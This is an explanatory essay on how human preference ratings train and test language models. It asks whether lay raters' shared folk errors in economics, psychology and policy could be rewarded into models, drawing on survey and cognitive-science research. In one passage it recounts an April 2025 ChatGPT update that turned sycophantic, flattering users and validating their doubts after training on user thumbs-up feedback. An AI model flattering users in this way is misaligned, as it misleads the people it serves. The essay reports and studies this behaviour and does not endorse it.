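# Overconfident human raters in economics, psychology and policy

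## How human ratings train and test language models

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train and test them partly on the judgments of raters, who read two or more answers to the same question and record which is better. Raters may be paid workers or users of the product. Expert raters have training in the subject of the question, and lay raters do not. The method depends on how well raters can recognise the better answer. There is reason to doubt that they can in economics, psychology and public policy, because many people without training feel able to judge these subjects and may misjudge them in the same direction.

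Suppose a rater is comparing two answers about how a rise in interest rates affects inflation. One is that higher rates reduce borrowing and spending, and weaker demand slows the rise in prices. Most economists hold this view, and it is why central banks raise rates when inflation is high. The other is that higher rates make it more expensive for firms to finance their stock and equipment, so they raise prices to pass the cost on to customers. This second answer is fluent, each step resembles ordinary experience, and surveys find that much of the public expects the same. The rater has to pick one, and the choice becomes data for training or testing a model.

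### From a choice to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. According to OpenAI's outline, quoted by Willison in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, engineers then fine-tune this base model on a broad set of ideal responses before applying reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and a score determines which become more likely in future. When the score comes from human preferences, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

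Raters first compare answers to the same prompt, sometimes on a graded scale. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes an eight-point scale for early versions of Claude that forced raters to favor one answer, and five-point scales elsewhere that allow a tie. Lambert writes that almost everyone reduces these grades to a pair, with one answer chosen and one rejected. The resulting records are called preference data.

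Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It reads a question and an answer and returns a single number. The link between these numbers and the raters' choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B, rA and rB are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is one half when the scores are equal, about 0.73 when A is one point ahead, and about 0.88 when A is two points ahead. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. If 73 of 100 raters chose the answer that higher rates push prices up, its best-fitting score would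 be about one point above that of the economists' answer.

The score reflects whatever influenced the raters, and the formula has no term for whether an answer is true. Lambert's list of these influences includes helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the rater's own culture and the design of the screen.

In the last step, the language model answers many new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model from changing too much. Because the reward model replaces the raters in this step, it also scores answers to questions that no rater saw. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the same rater choices.

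The usual argument for using human ratings is that judging an answer is easier than writing one. Lambert makes a strong version of this claim, that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. This is plausible for a poem about a goldfish, one of the lecture's examples, because everything that makes the poem good or bad is on the page. It is much less plausible for the interest-rate question, because both answers are clear and orderly, and a rater needs nearly the same knowledge to choose the correct one as the person who wrote it.

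### Ratings as a test

People also decide which model counts as the best. On Arena, a public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them or for a tie. The Bradley-Terry formula can turn these votes into a ranking, with rA and rB now representing the strength of each model rather than the quality of a single answer. According to Lambert, Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within about eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to companies.

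Developers run similar tests on their own users. In an A/B test, a company gives some users the old version of a model and others the new one, then compares their reactions. These tests can fail, as OpenAI found in April 2025. The company had begun to use ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as an additional reward signal, which weakened its primary one, according to a company statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers found the new model slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because users in A/B tests rated it well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. Researchers call this tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe sycophancy. The update went out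 on 25 April, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

Users' reactions had helped to train the model and were then used as grounds for approving it. Such a test can detect that a model has failed to learn what its raters like, but it is unlikely to detect that the model has learned their mistakes. Users noticed the April 2025 fault and complained about it within days, whereas a wrong account of inflation might draw no complaints.

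### Who the raters are in 2026

Contract workers do much of this work. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that data-work platforms supply it with crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". OpenAI has hundreds of contractors on a programme named Project Lily. Cox (2026) describes their routine in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*. They read a real prompt from a ChatGPT user, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and criticise several replies. Under their instruction guide, replies should give accurate help in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Any attentive reader can see whether a reply is warm, but a contractor has to know something about inflation, or look it up, to tell whether a reply about inflation is accurate.

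Raters may have little time to look things up. One of the thousands who work on Google's products through the contractor GlobalLogic had to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, according to a Guardian report that Casilli excerpts in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several contractors on OpenAI's projects, which can include more than ten thousand contractors, lost their jobs for handing the work to a chatbot. Another contractor, who had rated for various AI companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. Such work lowers the quality of the data, but random choices favour no particular answer, so enough careful raters will outvote them. The problem at issue here is shared error, a mistake that most raters make in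 the same direction. Hiring more raters does not remove it, and careful raters can make it too.

The companies have also moved towards specialists. Mercor, a San Francisco firm that recruits professionals to train models, paid around 30,000 people by the hour in early 2026, among them lawyers, doctors, financial consultants and cooks, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports. Raters are now less likely to be anonymous workers with no relevant training, but an expert in another subject may know little about economics or psychology. A lawyer who rates an answer about interest rates is a lay rater for that answer. Google's "super raters" needed a master's degree or a doctorate, and were typically writers, teachers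 and people from creative fields, according to a Wired report that Slashdot excerpted. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often a laboratory sends a question about inflation to someone who has studied it. Lambert similarly complains that, because commercial RLHF is closed, nobody outside can check whether a trained model reflects even the instructions that its raters received.

Ordinary users are by far the largest group of raters. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million users, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that the company uses their thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to train its models. Nobody selects these raters for their knowledge, and they rate answers to their own questions, many of which they presumably asked because they did not know the answer.

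A language model can also take the rater's place, as an "LLM judge". It receives the question, the candidate answers and often a rubric (a written list of criteria), and returns a choice or a score far more cheaply than a person could. Developers commonly train an LLM judge on human ratings or check how often it agrees with them. Internal documents seen by Wired suggest that GlobalLogic was using its human raters to train an automatic one for Google. If the human ratings share an error, a judge that repeats it will look accurate.

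### Questions that no program can check

Training no longer depends entirely on human opinion. When a program can check an answer, developers can reward the model for passing the check. The program might check that a sum is correct, that code passes its tests, or that a reply to "respond in all lowercase" contains no capitals. According to Lambert, developers use preferences when there is no right answer, for example to judge which of two poems is better or which of two tones is kinder.

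That account leaves out a large class of questions that are not matters of taste but that a program can't check either. For example, the evidence supports one answer about how interest rates affect inflation much better than the other, but no program can run that answer to see whether it works. A developer could write an answer key for this question. But users also ask whether their city should cap rents, or how to help a child who is falling behind at school, and a good reply is a page of claims, emphasis and caveats that an answer key can't anticipate. Most open questions in economics, psychology and policy are like this, so someone has to judge the replies.

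### Why raters might be wrong

Before chatbots were common, Irving and Askell (2019) considered a plan to align AI systems with human values by asking people many questions about which action or statement is better. Their paper, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, gives four reasons why the answers would not be reliably correct. First, people have cognitive and ethical biases, and a direct question mostly draws out a fast, intuitive reaction. Second, people may lack the knowledge a question requires. Judging whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, may require knowing both medicine and law. Third, some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, take more thought than a person has time for. Fourth, the correct answer may depend on the community. In a trust game, where one player gives money to another who decides how much to return, one community may expect at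 least half back and another may not.

Irving and Askell also expected the problem to grow as models improve, because a capable system can produce plausible answers with errors that are hard to notice. This can happen without any intention to deceive, since a system that learns only from human judgments may have no standard of truth other than which answers people call best. They proposed having two models debate in front of a human judge, and they called for experiments on the judges themselves.

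Irving and Askell's list only partly covers the interest-rate case. A sensible rater who knew they lacked the relevant knowledge would skip the question or look it up. The problem arises when raters lack the knowledge and don't notice, because they already have an answer from everyday experience. Irving and Askell do not treat that combination separately. They do observe that judgments of "better" mix facts with values. This matters for policy questions, where a rater may mark down an accurate account of the effects of rent caps because they sympathize with tenants.

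The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has since made these concerns a research problem. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda covers how to design rating procedures when human judges introduce systematic error into the training signal through idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. The agenda assumes that the quality of an output is knowable in principle, even if nobody can judge it immediately, and that the model has more information about the task than its raters do. The first assumption suits the question about interest rates, but it suits the question of whether to cap rents less well because part of that disagreement is about what people want.

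AISI proposes to study remedies that include giving more weight to raters who express more confidence and pooling the judgments of many raters. The first is sensible where confident raters are more often right, and the second where different people make different mistakes. Idiosyncratic mistakes should largely cancel out in a large enough pool, but a mistaken belief that most raters share will not. If they hold it confidently, weighting by confidence makes the error worse.

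### The worry in five premises

The argument for concern about economics, psychology and policy has five premises, each of which could be false.

1. In some fields, untrained people feel able to judge. This sense of being able to judge a question, whether or not one can, is felt competence. Few lay raters would have it for a proof in number theory, but prices, memory and crime are part of everyone's life.
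2. Their judgments in those fields depart from the best evidence in a shared direction. If untrained people merely guessed, their errors would scatter. The premise requires folk theories, meaning explanations that are common among people without training and conflict with the best available evidence.
3. Neither their confidence nor their numbers reveal this. Raters who are wrong are about as sure as raters who are right, and they agree with one another, so a developer who looks only at the ratings sees nothing amiss.
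4. Training and testing on these ratings reward answers that match the error. The reward model gives the folk theory a higher score, and a leaderboard or A/B test built on similar people confirms the result.
5. Models therefore give folk theories as answers.

The first three premises concern people and could be true without affecting a chatbot, for instance if laboratories sent economic questions to economists. The step from the fourth to the fifth can also be challenged. Before raters see its answers, a model is trained on many textbooks and research papers, and this training may outweigh a modest influence from preference data. The training text also includes many forum posts and opinion columns, so a model could repeat a folk theory that no rater rewarded. A wrong answer about inflation is therefore weak evidence against the raters unless someone compares the model before and after training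 on their ratings.

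## Why some fields feel easier to judge than they are

Untrained people feel able to judge some subjects they have never studied. In one shift, a rater might be asked whether two entangled particles can carry a message faster than light, whether capping rents reduces the number of homes to let, and whether venting, for instance by hitting a pillow, makes an angry person calmer. Physicists answer no to the first question, for reasons that lie in the mathematics of quantum theory, and most people without training in physics would admit that they have no idea. But the same people have probably paid rent and have certainly been angry, so an answer to the other two questions comes to mind at once and feels good enough to judge by.

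Felt competence is the sense that one is able to judge a question. It can be justified, as when a plumber hears about a dripping tap. It causes trouble when people know less than they think they do, because they then see no reason to check.

Feeling competent in a particular field is different from exaggerating one's knowledge of everything, as some people do. Jordan, Zajac and colleagues (2022), in *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, review research on "overclaiming", in which people profess to know terms that do not exist, perhaps to impress others. Such people would also claim to know about entangled particles. Premise 1 concerns how competent the same person feels in different fields, so it could hold for people who are modest about physics.

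Raters can also disagree about values without overestimating their knowledge. Two raters may both expect a rent cap to reduce the number of homes to let, yet disagree about whether protecting current tenants is worth that reduction. If the question is whether a city *should* cap rents, a rater may be confident partly because they know what they want. The question about anger is a cleaner test of overconfidence, because almost everyone wants the angry person to calm down.

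Premise 1 therefore contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that people feel more able to judge economics, psychology and policy than, say, physics. The second is that they are more confident in their judgment of these fields than their understanding justifies.

In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) calls lay theories "a mess" of gaps and contradictions, but argues that people manage anyway by relying on those who know more. People are fairly good at sensing where expertise exists. Keil asked 25 adults and 77 children whether various topics needed an expert. Adults saw that someone could be an expert on dogs that are good at hunting but not on dogs with red collars, and fourth graders did nearly as well. People also don't consult an expert when something seems self-evident. In Keil's example, a cell biologist asks nobody whether a cell is moving. A rater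 who finds the effect of a rent cap equally obvious will not ask anyone about it either.

### Which sciences seem hard

The most direct comparison between fields comes from *A Bump on a Bump?* by Keil, Lockhart and Schlegel (2010). They pretested questions about everyday phenomena in physics, chemistry, biology, psychology and economics to obtain sets that adults found equally hard to explain. The questions included why an egg turns solid when it cooks and why it is hard to understand two people who talk at once. Children from kindergarten to eighth grade and a group of adults then rated how hard each phenomenon was to understand, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard).

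*Unraveling the "obviousness" bias in psychology* (2011), a blog post about the study, reports that kindergartners rated the sciences as about equally hard. From second to eighth grade, children rated the psychology questions as much easier than the others. The perceived difficulty of economics relative to the other sciences fell sharply only in late childhood. Within psychology, children thought questions about the brain and cognition were harder than those about personality and social life. Among adults, the differences between fields disappeared.

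The adult result is weak evidence against premise 1. The researchers had picked questions that adults found equally hard, so another group of adults was very likely to find them equally hard too. The result doesn't show how adults would rate the questions they actually meet. The matching also established only that adults think the questions are equally hard, not that they are.

The researchers also asked adults how easy it would be to work out each answer just by living and watching things. On this more informative question, adults did rate psychology as easier than the natural sciences. This is close to felt competence but not quite the same, because someone can believe that experience would reveal an answer without believing that they already have it. Adults may also be right that daily life offers more evidence about conversation than about egg proteins. Extending the result to economics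 requires assuming that paying rent and buying groceries feel like watching an economy in the way that talking to people feels like watching minds.

The clinical psychologist Scott Lilienfeld argued in *Public Skepticism of Psychology* (2012) that people mistake their everyday familiarity with psychology's subject matter, such as memory, dreams and love, for an understanding of it. Few people have everyday experience of quarks or enzymes, so they are less likely to make this mistake about physics and biochemistry. Hindsight adds to the effect, because a finding about behaviour often seems obvious once stated, and the listener concludes that no research was necessary. Lilienfeld was explaining why many people doubt that psychology is a science, not testing their judgment in an experiment, but his argument fits the adults' ratings well. Training may not remove the tendency. *The Flatland Fallacy*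 describes a "folk understanding bias", the feeling that a simple explanation has captured a complex phenomenon, as a hazard for research psychologists too.

Some evidence also counts against a simple version of premise 1, in which psychology always feels easy. In *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, Zeveney and Marsh (2016) asked one group of people recruited online to rate their understanding of devices such as zippers, and another to rate their understanding of mental disorders, with items such as how the symptoms of depression develop. The mental disorders group gave lower ratings, averaging 2.98 on a seven-point scale against 3.65 for the devices. They also saw a wider gap between what experts and ordinary people know, and were less inclined to agree that "we fully understand" the subject.

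A survey in several countries, *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty* (2020), found a similar pattern. Over 70% of respondents said they could explain climate change, and over 70% said the same of healthy nutrition. The share was over 60% for poverty and over 40% for how medical drugs work. Respondents then saw three definitions and three explanations of each concept and chose the ones they thought scientists most widely accept. For poverty, 47% chose correctly, compared with the more than 60% who had said they could explain it. The gap was larger for climate change, a natural science subject, where only 41% chose correctly.

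How competent people feel to judge an answer therefore seems to depend more on the question than on its academic field. "Depression" is a diagnosis, so the word reminds people that there are doctors to ask. "Does it help to let your anger out?" doesn't bring an expert to mind, although it is just as much a question for psychologists. Similarly, people may defer to experts on the pricing of financial derivatives but not on rents. Premise 1 is most plausible for questions in everyday words about everyday situations, and chatbot users ask many of these.

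### Feeling that one knows how a thing works

The second claim, that the feeling exceeds the understanding, has much stronger support. The classic evidence comes from Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, who named the effect the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024) sets out their procedure:

1. Participants learn to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
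2. They rate how well they understand the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They write a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, in which each step causes the next.
4. They try a question that only someone who understands the mechanism could answer, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rate their understanding again on the same scale.

People rate their own understanding of a lock or a flush toilet lower after they try to explain how it works. Many realize only while explaining that they know one or two of the parts but not how the parts work together.

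People overestimate their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe the illusion as absent for procedures and greatly reduced for facts and narratives. These exceptions distinguish it from general overconfidence. A person who can't name the capital of Mongolia usually notices at once, but a person explaining a mechanism can always say something and may mistake a partial explanation for a complete one. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) suggests that this happens partly because people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Someone who has taken out a mortgage similarly knows how to use an interest rate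 without necessarily knowing how interest rates work.

In Zeveney and Marsh's second experiment, 100 people rated their understanding of eight mental disorders before and after either trying to explain them or listing as many of their characteristics as they could. Ratings fell from 2.98 to 2.31 among those who tried to explain the disorders, but barely changed among those who listed characteristics (2.97 before, 3.02 after). A rater who must write a sentence or two defending a choice is probably doing something closer to listing ("clear, gives examples, covers both sides"), so the rater may feel just as competent afterward.

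Researchers still disagree about what it means when people rate their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it. The usual account is that the attempt exposes particular gaps in their knowledge. But *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023), which describes three preregistered studies, reports that people who had tried to explain how a zipper works also said they knew less about how snow forms. Part of the drop must therefore be a general loss of confidence, so its size is a poor guide to how little someone knows about the item they tried to explain.

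Fernbach and colleagues (2013) applied the procedure to public policy in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. Americans rated how well they understood policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, then explained in detail how some of them would work. Afterward, they rated their understanding lower, and their positions became less extreme. Participants who instead listed reasons for their positions did not become more moderate.

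The finding that explaining a policy moderates people's political positions has not held up. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (Crawford and Ruscio, 2021) reports three close replications with about a thousand people in all. Participants again reported less understanding after trying to explain a policy, but their positions were as extreme as before. Premise 1 depends only on the part that replicated, that people overrate their understanding of how policies work. The part that failed also matters for raters, since someone may admit that they can't explain how a rent cap produces its effects and still prefer the same answer, either because their preference rests on values or because the admission doesn't affect it.

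The illusion is strong for zippers, so this evidence doesn't single out economics or psychology. It shows that people can confidently misjudge subjects that are neither emotive nor political, and it supports only the second half of premise 1. It doesn't establish premise 2, because a gap in someone's knowledge is not the same as a folk theory.

### Confidence after a little information

Raters already have some information about a question when they judge the answers. For example, they may half remember an article about inflation, and they have just read two answers about it. Two recent sets of experiments tested how a little information affects confidence.

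In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, Hong, Son and Kim (2026) gave 86 American undergraduates short medical cases. Students saw a patient's first symptoms, chose one of four illnesses, and stated their confidence from 25% to 100%. One group had no preparation, another studied a sheet of illnesses and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and a third kept the sheet throughout. The researchers measured overconfidence as average confidence minus the share of correct diagnoses.

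The five-minute group was the most overconfident. In the first experiment, this was partly because these students were about nine percentage points less accurate. In the second, the three groups were equally accurate, so the difference came from confidence. After the first symptoms, confidence exceeded accuracy by 28 points in the five-minute group, compared with 16 among students with no preparation and 12 among those who kept the sheet. Students could ask for more symptoms before settling on a diagnosis, and the five-minute group did so in 42% of cases, compared with 60% for the other two groups.

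This is close to the worry about raters, because a little knowledge left people no more accurate but surer of themselves and less inclined to look further. But the study is small, and the same students took part in both experiments. The third group also may not have known more. It had the sheet to hand, so it may have been better calibrated because it could check its answers rather than because it had studied longer.

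Jordan and colleagues asked 780 people to imagine that the pilot of a small plane was incapacitated and that they had to land it. Some first watched a silent video, under four minutes long, of pilots landing a plane, filmed from behind so that their hands were mostly hidden. A retired airline pilot judged the video "100% useless" as instruction. In the first experiment, viewers rated their confidence that they could land without dying at 38 out of 100 on average, compared with 29 for the rest. The retired pilot put the real chance of survival at 10 to 15%.

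People rated the expertise involved in flying at about 4.4 out of 5 whether or not they had seen the video, so watching it had not made flying seem easy. People can therefore know that a subject needs experts and still feel able to attempt it themselves, which makes that knowledge a weaker safeguard than Keil's account might suggest.

The effect also depended on the order of the questions. In the second experiment, the video raised confidence in surviving from 29 to 39, but only when the question about surviving came first. Half of the participants first rated whether they could land the plane as well as a pilot could, and their confidence in surviving was about 29 or 30 with or without the video. The order analysis was exploratory, but thinking about a real pilot may have reminded people of what they lacked.

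Several findings make it likely that reading a fluent AI answer raises a rater's confidence in the same way. Zeveney and Marsh cite experiments by Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in which people who had searched the internet for explanations of some phenomena felt better able to explain quite different ones. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (2022), learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) extends the point to AI and predicts that such illusions will grow as outside sources supply information more seamlessly.

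On that basis, a rater who starts with a vague opinion about interest rates and then reads a smooth paragraph on how firms pass their borrowing costs on to customers may feel better able to judge than a minute earlier. The added confidence would come from the same text the rater is judging. This is an inference, because the experiments used search engines, videos and symptom sheets, and participants never chose between two chatbot answers. Seeing two answers could even lower confidence, since equally fluent answers that contradict each other give the rater a reason to doubt both. A developer could test this cheaply by asking raters how able they feel to judge a question before and after they see the answers, then comparing any rise in confidence with how often they pick the answer that the evidence supports.

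## Lay and expert beliefs about the economy and public policy

Premise 2 is that untrained people depart from the best evidence in the same direction. Researchers can test this in economics by asking the public and economists the same factual questions, then checking whether the public's mistakes are random or tend in the same direction.

### Predicting what a shock does

In *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy*, Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2019) surveyed about 6,500 American households and 1,500 experts in several waves up to 2021. The main predictions come from about 2,200 of the households and 1,100 of the experts. Most of these experts were academics, and the rest worked mainly at central banks, other policy institutions and private firms.

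Each person considered two of four sudden changes to the economy. They predicted inflation and unemployment a year ahead, first with no change and then with it. The difference between the two predictions is the effect they believed the change would have, with any general optimism or gloom removed. The researchers also told everyone the current inflation and unemployment rates, which reduced the advantage of people who follow the news.

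The table shows how many in each group made the prediction that most experts made.

| Sudden change | Most experts' prediction | Experts | Households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil costs $30 a barrel more | Inflation rises | 84% | 71% |
| | Unemployment rises | 65% | 62% |
| Government spends more on defence | Inflation rises | 80% | 55% |
| | Unemployment falls | 80% | 43% |
| Central bank raises interest rates by half a point | Inflation falls | 67% | 30% |
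| | Unemployment rises | 72% | 51% |
| Income tax rises by one point | Inflation falls | 68% | 49% at most |
| | Unemployment rises | 69% | 55% |

Households mostly agree with experts about oil. They are split on how defence spending affects unemployment. 43% expect unemployment to fall and 39% expect it to rise, so their average prediction is close to zero, as you would expect if people didn't know the answer and shared no folk theory about it. Most households contradict the experts on only two of the eight questions, the effects of higher interest rates and higher taxes on inflation. Premise 2 is therefore true of only some of the economic questions in this survey.

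The clearest result comes from the interest-rate scenario, in which the US central bank unexpectedly raises its main rate from 2.5% to 3% and announces that its view of the economy has not changed. The announcement matters because central banks usually raise rates when inflation is already a problem, so people who have only noticed the two together might take a rise as a sign of inflation to come. Even so, 57% of households expected inflation to go up and 30% expected it to go down. On average, households predicted an increase of 0.17 percentage points, while experts predicted a decrease of 0.15. Only 11% of households gave the full textbook answer, that unemployment rises and inflation falls, compared with 55% of experts. If raters voted as these households predicted, the wrong answer about inflation would win by almost two to one.

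To find out why, the researchers asked a further 2,126 households and 375 experts what they had in mind while predicting. In the interest-rate scenario, households most often thought of firms' borrowing costs, which they expected to lead to higher prices or fewer jobs. Experts more often thought of weaker demand. Across the scenarios, some 20% to 30% of households also thought that firms would respond to weaker demand by *raising* prices to protect their profits, an idea that almost no expert chose. Differences in what came to mind accounted for about a third of the gap between the groups' inflation predictions. The rest is unexplained, partly because ticked boxes don't show how strong people think each effect is.

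The households' reasoning has some basis. Economists have studied how borrowing costs affect prices, and a good answer might mention this effect. But the households are wrong to expect it to outweigh the fall in demand.

Households also don't seem to hold their view firmly. In an experiment with 1,521 people, Andre and colleagues asked some of them what a rate rise does to demand for firms' products before asking about inflation. These people thought more about demand and predicted less inflation than people who went straight to the inflation question. The researchers suggest that people may form such theories "on the fly" from whatever the context brings to mind. If so, a rater who reads a clear explanation of the demand effect might accept it, whereas one who reads two answers might prefer the one that matches their first thought. The experiment doesn't show which would happen, because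 nobody in it had to choose between competing explanations.

The experts also disagreed among themselves. After the rate rise, 22% expected higher inflation and 15% expected lower unemployment. If we take the majority view as correct, an economist picked at random would get the direction of inflation wrong about one time in three. The experts' average predictions were close to published estimates of the effects of past rate changes, but Andre and colleagues warn against treating those estimates as the "correct" values. So even on a textbook question, a single expert is a much weaker standard than a panel.

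The form of the question also matters, because people can name plausible causes of a past event and still misjudge what a policy will do. In *The zero-sum mindset is no mystery*, Harford (2025) describes another survey, by Stantcheva and colleagues, of what Americans blame for the inflation of the early 2020s. They named the central bank, production costs and, most of all, government spending, a list that at first sight resembles the economists' own.

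### Whether economists are the biased ones

An older survey covers many more topics. In 1996 the *Washington Post*, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University telephoned 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists with doctorates and asked both groups the same questions. The economist Bryan Caplan's *What Makes People Think like Economists?* (2001) analyses 37 of the questions and lists the average answers. The table below shows the averages for some possible reasons why the economy was "not doing better than it is", with each scored 0 for "not a reason at all", 1 for a minor reason and 2 for a major one.

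| Possible reason | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid spending is too high | 1.52 | 0.15 |
| Companies are sending jobs overseas | 1.59 | 0.47 |
| Business profits are too high | 1.27 | 0.17 |
| Technology is displacing workers | 1.26 | 0.29 |
| There are too many immigrants | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| People are not saving enough | 1.39 | 1.50 |
| Education and job training are inadequate | 1.57 | 1.63 |

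Laypeople and experts agreed about saving and education but disagreed sharply about foreigners, profits and machines. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan sorts the disagreements into four biases: the public underestimates the benefits of markets, underestimates the benefits of dealing with foreigners, measures prosperity by employment rather than production, and is too pessimistic about the economy.

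Caplan tested two reasons why economists, rather than the public, might be the biased ones. Economists are well paid and have secure jobs, so they might mistake what is good for them for what is good for the country. They might also be conservatives who use economics to support their politics. The survey recorded each person's income, job security, party and ideology, among other things. Caplan used these data to estimate what a person with average circumstances and average politics would believe if they also had a doctorate in economics. If money and politics explained the gap, this imaginary person would answer like the rest of the public.

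*Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics* (Caplan, 2002) reports that economists' circumstances explained less than 20% of the gap between their beliefs and the public's. Taking ideology into account made the gap slightly larger, because the economists in the survey were a little to the left of the public. Economists worried less about high profits than very conservative Republicans did, and less about immigration than very liberal Democrats did. The effect of economic training also remained large after accounting for general education.

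This is good evidence against the two rival explanations, but it doesn't show that the economists are right. They could share a mistake they picked up in graduate school, and adjusting for income or party wouldn't reveal it. Caplan accepts that ruling out these explanations doesn't prove the economists right, but adds that better-educated people in general lean towards their answers. He is also arguing for a position, that societies should rely less on democracy and more on markets.

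Many of the survey's questions also mix facts with wants. Someone who says that profits are "too high" may be objecting that they are unfair rather than making a claim about growth. A question about what caused a recent increase in petrol prices is more clearly factual. 73% of the public chose oil companies' attempts to raise their profits, while 85% of economists chose supply and demand. Even someone who dislikes oil companies can notice that they presumably wanted high profits the year before too, when petrol was cheaper.

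The petrol question also suggests that general education might not help a rater much. Caplan estimates that about 23% of otherwise average members of the public would choose supply and demand, and about 31% if they had postgraduate education. The figure for economists was 81%. A developer who hires raters with master's degrees in subjects other than economics should therefore expect only a modest improvement on a question like this.

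### Why the mistakes lean one way

*Bias* may be the wrong word for these errors. Overcoming Bias' *Are The Big Four Econ Errors Biases?* proposes "correlated errors" instead, if they come mainly from ignorance of economics. A reward model learns the errors whatever their cause, but the cause affects the remedy, because raters who are only ignorant might do better after reading a page of explanation.

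Ignorance alone leaves something unexplained, however. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer and the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen point out that people who know nothing about quantum mechanics have vague or random opinions about it, or none. People who know nothing about economics often have quite specific ones. Boyer (2021), in *How People Think about the Economy*, includes the pair's list of eight "folk-economic beliefs":

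1. International trade is zero-sum, so one country's gain is another's loss.
2. Immigrants "steal" jobs.
3. Immigrants abuse the welfare system.
4. Welfare programmes are necessary, but scroungers abuse them.
5. Markets are bad for society.
6. The profit motive harms general welfare.
7. The labour that goes into a product is the source of its value.
8. Price regulation, such as rent control, has the effects that governments intend.

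Boyer and Petersen argue that lay beliefs about the economy spread because they fit intuitions that evolved in small groups of foragers. People in those groups had to notice who took more than they gave, choose fair partners and guard against rival groups. The resulting mental systems work automatically, and people are aware of the conclusions but not the reasoning behind them. A headline about Chinese sales to the United States can trigger these systems because it describes one group receiving resources from another, and people are quick to see a rival group's gain as their own group's loss. They then form an explicit belief, such as "trade makes us poorer", from that feeling. Because these beliefs come from separate intuitions, they can contradict each other, and the same person can think that immigrants take all the jobs and that they live on benefits.

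Boyer and Petersen's theory predicts that Americans will worry more about trade with China than about the same trade with Britain. It also predicts that they will find it more plausible that growth in China harms the United States than that growth in Vermont harms Texas. Researchers could test these predictions, but it is harder to test whether a particular belief comes from the evolved systems that Boyer and Petersen name, because different combinations of systems could produce the same belief.

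The list is weaker evidence for premise 2 than it may appear. Boyer and Petersen call the evidence for these beliefs "scattered and unsystematic", and they reconstructed some of the beliefs from political speeches and journalism. They decline to say which of them are false. The blog Conversable Economist notes that many are true in some settings and false in others. The claim that trade eliminates jobs, for instance, is true of some towns and industries even if the country as a whole gains.

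In a commentary on the theory, *Do the folk actually hold folk-economic beliefs?*, Tappin, Ross and McKay (2018) object that survey evidence, on balance, suggests people may hold positive beliefs about the economic impact of immigration. If they are right, two of the eight beliefs are less common than the theory assumes, and a developer who used the list to predict raters' errors would look for the wrong ones. Beliefs about immigration also vary widely between people, so they are a poor example of a shared error.

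### Whether people understand a simple purchase

Jern (2018), in *People are intuitive economists under the right conditions*, makes a different objection, that Boyer and Petersen chose mostly beliefs about whole economies, such as trade between nations. If people have an evolved understanding of exchange, it should serve them fairly well in the small exchanges it evolved for. This is plausible, since few people need a course in economics to see why meat is cheaper in a town with several butchers. Boyer and Petersen accept that someone can believe this while also believing that markets are bad.

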